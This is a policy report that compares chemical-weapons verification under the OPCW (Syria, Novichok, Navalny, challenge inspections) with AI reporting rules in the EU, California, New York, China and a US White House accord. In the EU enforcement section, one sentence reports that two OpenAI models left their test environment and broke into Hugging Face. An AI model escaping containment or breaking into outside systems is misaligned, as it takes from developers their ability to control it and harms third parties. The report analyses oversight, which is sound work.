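| Alexei Navalny | Five governments analysed samples from his body | The quantity was tiny, and the toxin is on no schedule |
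| Tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine | Ukraine collected grenades and soil | Governments declare riot control agents, but the OPCW does not routinely inspect them |

Inspectors came closest to a discovery of their own in November 2018, when they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a site of Syria's state weapons research centre. Six years later, according to the OPCW, Syria had still not given them enough information to close the matter. But this was not a routine inspection, since the Executive Council had ordered visits to Barzah twice a year, with sampling and access to every room, because it already distrusted Syria's declaration.

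### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, under threat of American military action, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared but came to doubt that the declaration was complete.

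A special team spent the next decade questioning Syrian officials about gaps and inconsistencies in the country's declaration. The government of Bashar al-Assad amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and six warfare agents it had left out. In March 2026, the OPCW said it had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised, and that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme.

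Checking a declaration can expose a lot, at least when a dedicated team works on one country for ten years, but no ordinary chemical plant gets nearly that much attention. The team also could not make Assad's government tell the truth, and the government refused to let in a separate OPCW team whose job was to identify who had carried out chemical attacks.

After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors in, gave them more than 50,000 pages of documents, and helped them interview experts from the old programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting, reports that in June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, and that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42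 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014.

Even with a cooperative government, the search is difficult. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been taken to a scrapyard a month earlier and reportedly destroyed. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

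Russia disputes the OPCW's handling of the case. At a meeting in June 2026, the Russian delegate said the OPCW was assigning blame for the new finds without an adequate investigation, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September, Russia accused the OPCW of dragging the case out for over ten years to put pressure on Syria, but it welcomed the Executive Council's decision in July to restore Syria's treaty rights, which States Parties had suspended in 2021.

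The random draw for industry inspections includes only sites that governments have declared, so Syria's hidden sites were never in it. The case therefore tests the industry rules only indirectly. It mainly shows how much the OPCW depends on governments to tell it where to look.

### Chlorine

Syria did not have to declare its chlorine when it joined the Convention, because the gas has so many civilian uses (Masterson, 2021, *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*). The negotiators left chlorine off all the schedules. It also contains no carbon, so producing it in any quantity does not make a plant an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF).

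The general purpose criterion still makes a cylinder of chlorine a chemical weapon if someone intends to drop it on a town. Reports of such attacks began in 2014. One of the deadliest was at Douma in April 2018, where a bomb made from a gas cylinder killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020).

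Listing chlorine in Schedule 3 would probably have made little difference. Producers would have reported their output once a year in wide ranges, buyers would have been exempt, and a few missing cylinders would not have changed anyone's declaration. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's course *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* makes the broader point that a government that has lost its sarin and mustard gas can still wage chemical warfare with industrial chemicals.

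Listing a chemical does not help much against armed groups either. The OPCW concluded in 2024 that Islamic State units had fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. Sulfur mustard is on Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls in the treaty. But those controls work through governments, and Islamic State was fighting the Syrian government, which had made the declarations.

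### Poisonings in Salisbury and Russia

In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW analysed samples and confirmed the type of agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, and specialists knew long before Salisbury that the schedules left most of them out. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, written around 2007, Tucker gave two reasons: Russia would not acknowledge having developed them, and several Western governments feared that listing them would reveal their structures to terrorists and other states. After Salisbury, States Parties agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020.

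Two months later, a Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a flight within Russia. He survived, and Moscow denied involvement. In Malaysia in 2017, the killers of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, had used VX, which has been on Schedule 1 from the beginning. Listing a chemical makes holding it a clearer breach, but inspectors have little chance of finding a few grams that a government has decided to hide.

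Navalny died in a Russian prison colony in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that their national investigations had found epibatidine, a lethal toxin, in samples from his body, and concluded that it had poisoned him. Epibatidine originally comes from a South American frog, but chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s. They hoped to develop it into a painkiller but gave up because the margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small.

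Russian authorities had attributed the death to natural causes. The OPCW's public account of the exchange lists three Russian diplomatic notes from February and March 2026 but doesn't include what Russia argued in them. The Director-General did not judge the evidence, but he told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory.

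Epibatidine is not on any of the Convention's schedules. It is a discrete organic chemical without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, so a plant making it would have to file a declaration only if its total output of such chemicals exceeded 200 tonnes a year. An assassination would require far less than that. Lowering the threshold to 20 tonnes, or even to one, would cover many more ordinary factories but still miss a laboratory that makes a few grams.

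### Riot control agents in Ukraine

The treaty lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies from using them as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 countries had declared that they held such agents. The OPCW visited Ukraine three times at Ukraine's request. Laboratories found the tear gas CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukrainian investigators had taken near the front line. Ukraine had asked the OPCW to identify the chemical but not to establish who had used it.

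The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) acknowledges the gap in the rules. Governments declare these agents but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot confirm that they stay with the police.

The OPCW also cannot open an inquiry unless a State Party asks for one. Its staff in The Hague have followed allegations of chemical attacks during Sudan's civil war, but the Director-General told governments in March 2026 that he had no authority to act on his own initiative.

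### Challenge inspections

The treaty covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Under Article IX, any State Party can demand an inspection of any place in another State Party, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, but only by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members) within 12 hours.

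The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them onto the site. That may be enough time to move some evidence, though probably not to remove every trace of a production line.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection or used a related procedure in the treaty, the investigation of alleged use. The OPCW still trains its inspectors for both.

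Governments rarely explain why they have not requested an inspection, but several reasons seem likely. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify it. If the inspectors arrive too late or look in the wrong building, the accused country can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused country can also retaliate with a request of its own. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

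Governments can also respond without using the treaty's most confrontational procedure. They can ask each other for clarification, or invite OPCW experts to analyse samples on their own territory, as Britain and Ukraine did. For Syria, the OPCW set up separate missions to check the declaration, establish whether attacks had happened and identify the attackers. None of these options gives inspectors a right to enter a suspected site on short notice.

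The longer governments wait to request a challenge inspection, the more dramatic the first request will look. More than two decades after the treaty took effect, Greengarden called a challenge inspection of Syria "uncharted territory" in a subtitle. Masterson suggests that the lack of precedent may have led Assad to think he could keep and use some chemical weapons at little risk, and argues that using challenge inspections could deter others.

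The prospect of a challenge inspection could plausibly deter a government from using chemical weapons, but Syria is not a very good example. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in April 2017, and the chemical attack on Douma came a year later. If missiles didn't deter Assad, the prospect of an inspection probably wouldn't have either. Challenge inspections might work better against a government that cares about its reputation and still denies having a chemical weapons programme.

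### The critics' case

Tucker's main complaint was that the treaty bans far more than the OPCW checks. The negotiators knew that the schedules would miss some chemicals, so they added four safeguards: inspections of OCPFs, sampling, challenge inspections, and national laws. Tucker thought governments had failed to use any of them effectively.

In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that the number of unscheduled chemicals that could serve as weapons had grown significantly, and that the inspection system, perhaps apart from challenge inspections, "would at this moment not be capable of detecting such a violation". The OPCW has since added some unscheduled chemicals to the database that inspectors take to sites, but this helps only if inspectors take samples, which they rarely do.

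Critics also think the OPCW spreads its inspections over too many harmless plants. Tucker cited an estimate that 10 to 15% of OCPFs had flexible equipment that could make warfare agents or their precursors. If that share still holds, it would be roughly 460 to 690 of today's 4,617 sites. At the 2024 rate of 137 OCPF inspections a year, inspectors could visit all of them in about five years if they visited no other OCPFs. The limits on inspections per country and the wish to spread visits around the world rule this out. The OPCW would also have to identify these sites, and the short OCPF declaration doesn't cover equipment.

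Inspectors spent most of their time on the destruction of old stockpiles, and Tucker proposed moving them to OCPFs as a remedy. The stockpiles are now gone, so we can see what happened.

| Inspector days | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons destruction facilities | 15,519 | 163 |
| Sites with scheduled chemicals | 1,379 | 1,082 |
| OCPFs | 1,272 | 1,141 |

Inspectors spent 10% less time at OCPFs in 2024 than in 2005. The OPCW used another 820 inspector days for non-routine missions, but most of the time freed up when chemical weapons destruction ended did not go to any other kind of inspection. Governments evidently preferred a smaller inspectorate to more industry visits.

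Some of them had objected to more OCPF inspections from the start. At a review conference in 2003, Pakistan argued that inspections of relatively harmless chemicals should not displace inspections of scheduled ones. Many developing countries have OCPFs but few plants that make scheduled chemicals, so they would have received more of the extra visits. Tucker suggested that Western governments could persuade these countries by paying for more cooperation in peaceful chemistry under Article XI.

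### Smaller plants and faster chemistry

The thresholds date from 1992 and are based on tonnage, as a proxy for danger. In 2007, Tucker was concerned that small multipurpose plants were becoming more automated and flexible. Such a plant may make too little to appear on the OPCW's list.

Potent drugs raise a similar problem, because a small quantity contains a very large number of doses. In 2024 States Parties discussed "highly active pharmaceutical ingredients" in their consultations on industry inspections. In November 2025 the Director-General warned that scientific progress now allows people to develop and produce toxic chemicals without any verification by the OPCW. He called this a new risk and asked governments to treat it as a priority.

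Artificial intelligence may add to the problem. A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers, set up in December 2024, had completed a report on AI by March 2026, but the full advisory board had not yet adopted it. The report's subjects include automated and remotely operated laboratories, software that predicts a molecule's properties, the reliability of data, and AI governance. Prediction software could speed up the search for new chemicals, including harmful ones, and automated laboratories could reduce the number of people needed to make and test them. Neither change would necessarily show up in a plant's yearly tonnage.

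The legal ban covers new chemicals without amendment, but the declaration rules have to be updated, which is much harder. Governments could add newly discovered chemicals to the schedules, but they would first have to know about them and agree to name them publicly. They added the Novichoks only after more than a decade of debate and an attempted murder. Lowering the declaration thresholds would bring in small plants, but also a great many ordinary ones, and the OPCW already cannot pay for all the inspections it has planned.

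These changes matter less for a large military programme. An army that wants to use chemical weapons across a whole front still needs a lot of agent, as well as munitions, storage and trained troops. New technology might make parts of this easier to hide, but the whole operation would still be large.

### The defenders' case

Defenders can reply that the drafters designed the industry rules out of concern about states with arsenals, not to catch assassins. Eight countries eventually declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and a government that wanted to build a stockpile near that size would find a large civilian chemical plant very useful.

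Inspections make it riskier for a government to make chemical weapons at a declared plant. It would have to falsify production records, explain the missing raw materials and keep the staff quiet, and inspectors might arrive with five days' notice. A secret plant would avoid these problems, but it would cost more and lack the cover of an ordinary business. Even a small chance of inspection may be enough to make a cautious government build a secret plant, which foreign intelligence services might find.

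The declarations also provide a baseline. A government that learns of an unfamiliar chemical plant in another country can ask whether it is on the OPCW's list, and a relevant plant that is missing needs an explanation. The declarations work less well as a baseline for trade, because exporters' and importers' figures disagree so often that a suspicious shipment would be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake.

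Another benefit is that the OPCW has trained inspectors, laboratories and contacts in almost every country when a crisis comes. In Syria in 2026, the first bombs were destroyed only about three months after the hidden munitions were discovered. Industry inspections help maintain inspectors' skills between crises, although training exercises could partly serve the same purpose. The Syrian operation also relied on people with experience of weapons sites, which inspectors do not get from visiting ordinary chemical plants.

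The best-documented benefit is that more countries have passed national laws. By early 2026, 131 States Parties had reported laws covering all the initial measures, 24 more than in 2013 (OPCW, 2026). The Marshall Islands adopted its law in September 2025, two months after its officials and members of parliament visited The Hague for advice.

These laws cover some of what the thresholds leave out. A prosecutor can charge someone who makes a few grams of a nerve agent in a garage, even though no declaration would list the garage. The treaty is only partly responsible for these laws, because Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires countries to pass laws against chemical weapons in the hands of terrorists. The duty to legislate also does not depend on random inspections, so a treaty with the same legal obligations and no OCPF visits could have produced many of the same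 laws.

### What a clean inspection record is worth

The argument that inspections deter governments is the hardest to test. The OPCW sees a civilian plant that follows the rules whether the government decided against using it for weapons because of the inspections or never considered doing so. Comparing the years before and after 1997 does not help much either, because the end of the Cold War and the ban itself also changed what governments wanted.

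Records from inside a weapons programme could provide better evidence. The Syrian documents might show whether officials considered using declared civilian plants after 2013 and what put them off. But Syria is only one case, and an unusual one, because it joined the treaty with a large programme already in place.

It is easier to estimate what the lack of discoveries says about cheating at declared plants. Suppose that $k$ OCPFs each hide a weapons programme for ten years. Each has a 3.1% chance of a visit in any year, as in 2024, and inspectors who visit have a chance $d$ of recognizing the programme. If all these chances are independent, the probability that every programme escapes detection is

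$$(1 - 0.031d)^{10k}$$

| Hidden programmes | Inspectors recognize 10% | Inspectors recognize 50% | Inspectors recognize 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 86% | 75% |
| 5 | 86% | 46% | 24% |
| 20 | 54% | 4% | Under 1% |

If inspectors recognize at least half of the weapons programmes they visit, twenty programmes at declared plants would be very unlikely to all stay hidden for ten years. Ten years without a detection is therefore decent evidence that cheating at declared plants is not widespread. It is very weak evidence against a single programme, which would probably go undetected even if inspectors recognized nine out of ten of the programmes they visited. It is no evidence about undeclared sites, which inspectors never visit.

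The result depends heavily on $d$, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of it. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but this doesn't provide an estimate, because they record an uncertainty when they lack records or access, and a well-prepared cheat would supply both. The OPCW could estimate $d$ roughly by asking some volunteer plants to set up false records and harmless stand-ins for suspicious equipment, then counting how often inspectors noticed. A few dozen such trials would cost little compared with a year of inspections, and would show whether it is better to spend money on more visits or on better ones.

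## Reporting duties that AI developers and fine-tuners already face

The European Union, China and California already require some AI developers to report, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, but no international body keeps a list of developers like the OPCW's list of plant sites. Except in China, who has to report depends mainly on training compute, much as it depends on tonnage under the chemical rules.

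Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the size of the model and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes them, the model is "open-weight", and anyone can download, run and alter it.

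Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example on legal documents to make it more useful to lawyers. It usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers it | What they report, and to whom | What the public sees | Who checks |
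|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above about 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, to the EU's AI Office if it asks | A summary of the training data | The AI Office |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | A notification within two weeks, and later any serious incidents, to the Commission | A list of the models | The AI Office, which can test the model |
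| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety incidents and risk summaries, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The Attorney General can sue; no routine inspections |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same developers | Identity, ownership and safety incidents, to the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | A new office in that department |
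| China's filing system | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment, to the internet regulator | The names of filed services | Officials, before launch |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing to the government on a regular basis | A plan for safety controls | Auditors that the companies hire |

### The two levels of the EU AI Act

The EU's duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the firm is based. Offering the model as a download or through an online interface counts as putting it on the market, and so does using it internally if it is essential to a service for customers.

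The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a simpler indicator, which a model meets if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. It had decided that some of its reference models were unrepresentative because academics and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

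The indicator is only a presumption. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, but they can cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission's official copy of *Article 53* of the Act lists four duties for providers at this level. They must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give other documentation to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires a regular filing like the OCPF's annual entry, so the Commission has to find out for itself which models exist.

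According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities", which makes them models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers generally plan their computing budgets in advance, so the duty can begin before training has finished.

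The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that nobody has reported. It must publish an up-to-date list of these models, although it may leave out trade secrets.

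Once a model is in this group, its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

### Open models and modified models in the EU

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, do not need a representative there. They must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the conditions for the exemptions: the licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, the provider must not charge for it, and the weights and information about the architecture and use must be public.

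The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that gives away a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP has the same duties as one that sells access.

The Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes this has happened when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. The firm then needs to document only its own changes and the new training data.

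Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, those who cannot estimate it use a threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission says the one-third threshold is high and will exclude most fine-tuning. The threshold is only the Commission's interpretation, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. A court could conceivably decide that a modification that uses little compute but removes a model's safeguards is a significant change in its systemic risk. For now, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

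### Enforcement in the EU

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, can demand documents and access to a model. It has also opened complaint channels for the public, firms that build on a model and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

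The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and two sets of questions, one about safety and the other about copyright and transparency.

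So the EU does check, but it chooses whom to question and has no schedule of visits or random draw. People disagree about whether it checks enough. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes wider criticism in October that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

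### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", firms that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's upper one.

California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

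Frontier developers must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include thefts of model weights and losses of control that injure or kill someone.

Firms with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the Office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. These assessments matter because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

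The public will see little of what goes to the Office. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy, and developers submit the risk summaries confidentially. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says that from 2027 the Office will publish a yearly report on the incidents without naming the developers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, but no official routinely compares a published framework with what the developer does.

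Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes its main definitions from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical, so a developer can presumably write one set for both states.

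Two differences make New York's law look more like a register. First, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. Second, each of these developers pays a fee to cover its share of the department's costs of running the system. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with revenue of $500 million. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

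New York also requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. A new office within the department will receive the reports and oversee developers.

### China's filing system

China's rules depend on who can use a service, not on the model's training compute. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and purely internal use.

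Article 17 of the Measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, that covers most public chatbots. The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits its own safety assessment, the rules it used for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

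A 2024 Chinese technical standard called for a safety assessment with at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 more that the model should refuse to answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the second group. Officials also question the model themselves before approving it, so China's system is the only one of the six with routine government testing before launch.

But the tests have a different purpose from the American and European rules. Özcan and colleagues describe the Measures as concerned mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the unexpected behavior of advanced systems. A high pass rate shows that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, but gives little indication of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

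A service that directly uses a model someone else has already filed, for example through an online interface, needs only a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. It must display the underlying model's name and filing number so that users and officials can trace the model to its developer. The regulator counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones at the end of 2024.

The lighter procedure is for services that use the filed model without changing it. A firm that has fine-tuned the weights would probably need a full filing, even if its changes were small. China's rules may therefore apply to many fine-tuners that the EU's rules do not cover, provided they offer their models to the Chinese public.

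On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but would not cover giving foreigners access to it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

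### Federal rules in the United States

The US government briefly had its own reporting system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies were to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

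The federal government now relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. (The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.)

The two-page accord has four parts, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Each company should:

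- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and make sure that problems get fixed.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date.

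The accord is a weak source of information for governments. The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord does leave open turning its measures into law later.

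### One fine-tuned model under every rule

Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model that took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model on legal documents, using 10^22 FLOP, and sells the result to law firms in Europe and the United States.

The firm's share of the compute is tiny. Relative to the original training, it is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 0.03\%$$

To become a provider under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP (a third of 3×10^25), but it has used only a thousandth of that amount.

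| Rule | Test | Does the firm have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP for the modification | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP in total; the model has about 3×10^25 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same compute test | No |
| China's filing system | A service offered to the public in mainland China | No, unless it expands there |
| White House accord | One of six signatories | No |

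The firm does not have to tell anyone that its model exists, but other parts of the AI Act may still apply to its product. If it sells a chatbot, it must make sure users know they are talking to an AI. If it later adapts the model to screen job applicants, it will have to register that product in an EU database of high-risk systems once the relevant rules apply in December 2027. This registration duty depends on how the product is used, regardless of how much compute is involved.

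The original developer's model is above 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the European Commission and cannot use the open-source exemption. But this model would not make it a frontier developer in California or New York, because 3×10^25 FLOP is less than a third of those states' threshold.

As a rough estimate, if one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours and costs about $17,000. The firm could spend a thousand times as much, around $17 million, before it reached the EU threshold at which the Commission would treat it as a provider.

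The allowance is much smaller if the original model was trained with much less compute. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, normally the minimum to count as general-purpose, a third is about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, or $58,000 at the same prices. A firm that spends $100,000 on fine-tuning would become a provider if it started from that model, but not from the far more capable one in the example. A fine-tuner that uses less than 3.3×10^22 FLOP will almost never become a provider, whichever general-purpose model it starts from.

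Firms like the one in the example are therefore largely unknown to regulators outside China. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and the compute thresholds would exclude the makers of nearly all of them. The next question is which of these firms, if any, a registration system should include.

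## Who would register, and above what threshold, in a similar system for AI models

The rules for declaring chemical plants specify the unit to register, the quantity that triggers the duty to declare, the products considered especially dangerous, the exemptions, and the office that collects the forms. Each of these has a rough counterpart in AI, and three published proposals show what those might look like.

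*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it publicly, but would not need a licence. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses when people who modify someone else's model should have to register as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban large training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and put clusters of AI chips on an international register. Its challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An earlier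 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed some of the Convention's principles.

| Chemical rule | Closest AI counterpart | Where the counterpart fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plant site | A developer, a model or a cluster of chips | A model can move anywhere once someone has trained it |
| Yearly tonnage | Training compute | One copy of a model can serve without limit |
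| Schedules of named chemicals | A list of dangerous capabilities | Finding a capability takes testing, and governments have agreed on no list |
| Lower threshold for PSF chemicals | A lower compute threshold for models trained on biology, chemistry or hacking | Large general models learn the same subjects |
| Exemption for hydrocarbons and explosives | Exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars | Some exempt models could have harmful uses too |
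| National Authority | The EU's AI Office, China's internet regulator and offices in some US states | They collect different things and report to no common body |

### Developers, models or chips

A chemical plant stays in one place and has one operator. An AI developer may train a model in a rented data center in one country, run it in several others, and then publish the weights, after which anyone can run it anywhere. A register could therefore list developers, models or chips.

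A cluster of AI chips is the closest counterpart to a plant site, because it has an address and inspectors can count its chips. Under the treaty draft, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each entry would give the cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and governments would update the register every 90 days. Like an OCPF, a cluster would be registered because of what it could make. But the owner may rent the chips to someone else, so the register would not show who trained which model.

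McKernon and colleagues would list models instead. They would let a developer group similar models into a "family" and file complete details only for the most capable version. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, training compute or amount of training data. A register needs a rule like this because families can grow large. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, began as eight models and had grown to at least 50 by 2024.

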